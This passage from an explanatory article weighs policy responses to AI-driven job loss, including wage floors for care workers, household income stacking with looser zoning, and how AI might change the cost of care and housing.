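Restrepo's ceiling on pay means these policies could fail when workers need them most. If AI can do an hour's work for $15, a wage floor of $20 gives the employer a reason to automate. Floors are more promising where machines can't do the job. Raising a typical home care aide's pay from about $17 an hour to $20 would add about $5,800 a year for full-time work. Doing so for 4.7 million aides would cost roughly $27 billion a year, and taxpayers would cover much of it through Medicaid.

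### Several small incomes under one roof

Lind thinks the choice between a well-paid job and a universal payment is false and reflects how professionals live. Many working-class households already combine wages with side jobs, rent from a lodger, a grandparent's pension and unpaid work such as childcare and repairs. If AI caused mass unemployment, Lind would gradually raise existing benefits such as child allowances, Social Security and food stamps rather than create a universal payment or capital accounts.

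Lind's other main proposal is to loosen local rules that stop people from running businesses at home, building "granny flats" or renting rooms to people outside the family. AI could help a home baker with accounts and marketing. About half of small businesses operate from a home or began in one.

Suppose a home care aide who owns a house lives with a partner, a child and a retired parent:

| Income | Per year |
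|---|---|
| Aide's full-time pay | $35,800 |
| Partner's home baking business | $6,000 |
| Rent from a lodger | $8,400 |
| Grandparent's Social Security | $24,000 |
| **Total** | **$74,200** |

Apart from the aide's pay, the amounts are illustrative. This family could probably manage, and losing one source of income would not ruin it. But without the house and the grandparent, the total falls to $41,800. About a third of American households rent their homes, including many of the families who most need the money. Lind's grandmother, who rented a bedroom to students, owned the house and had a steady job at a bank.

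Benefits can also work against this way of living, because food stamps shrink as a family's other income rises, so each new source of income adds less than it seems to. And if many office workers lost their pay, home businesses would lose customers. Lind's approach could help many families through a gradual decline in good jobs, and looser zoning would cost the government very little. In a severe slump, most of the money would have to come from the benefits, and taxpayers would face the same cost problem as with universal cash.

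### Cheaper services, expensive homes

Households would need less income if AI lowered the cost of living, but it may not reduce their largest bills much. Suppose AI halves the "everything else" part of the $5,000 monthly budget, cuts health costs by a fifth, and makes food and driving a tenth cheaper. The family would save $520 a month, or about 10%, but a 37% rise in rent and utilities would cancel out that saving.

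Care is likely to become more expensive relative to other things. If AI makes most workers more productive but a carer can still look after only four toddlers, nurseries have to raise pay to keep their staff, and fees go up. Imas calls this a labour market solution because it keeps people in work. But unless the government pays part of the bill, the higher wages are funded by parents' fees, including those of parents who need childcare before they can take a job.

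Land is even harder to supply, because nobody can make more of it where people want to live. Robots might eventually make building cheaper, but that won't lower rents much where zoning rules prevent new homes. Landlords in those places could also take part of any cash payment by raising rents, since tenants would have more to spend. Letting people build more homes would therefore help households buy more with cash payments, dividends and wage top-ups.
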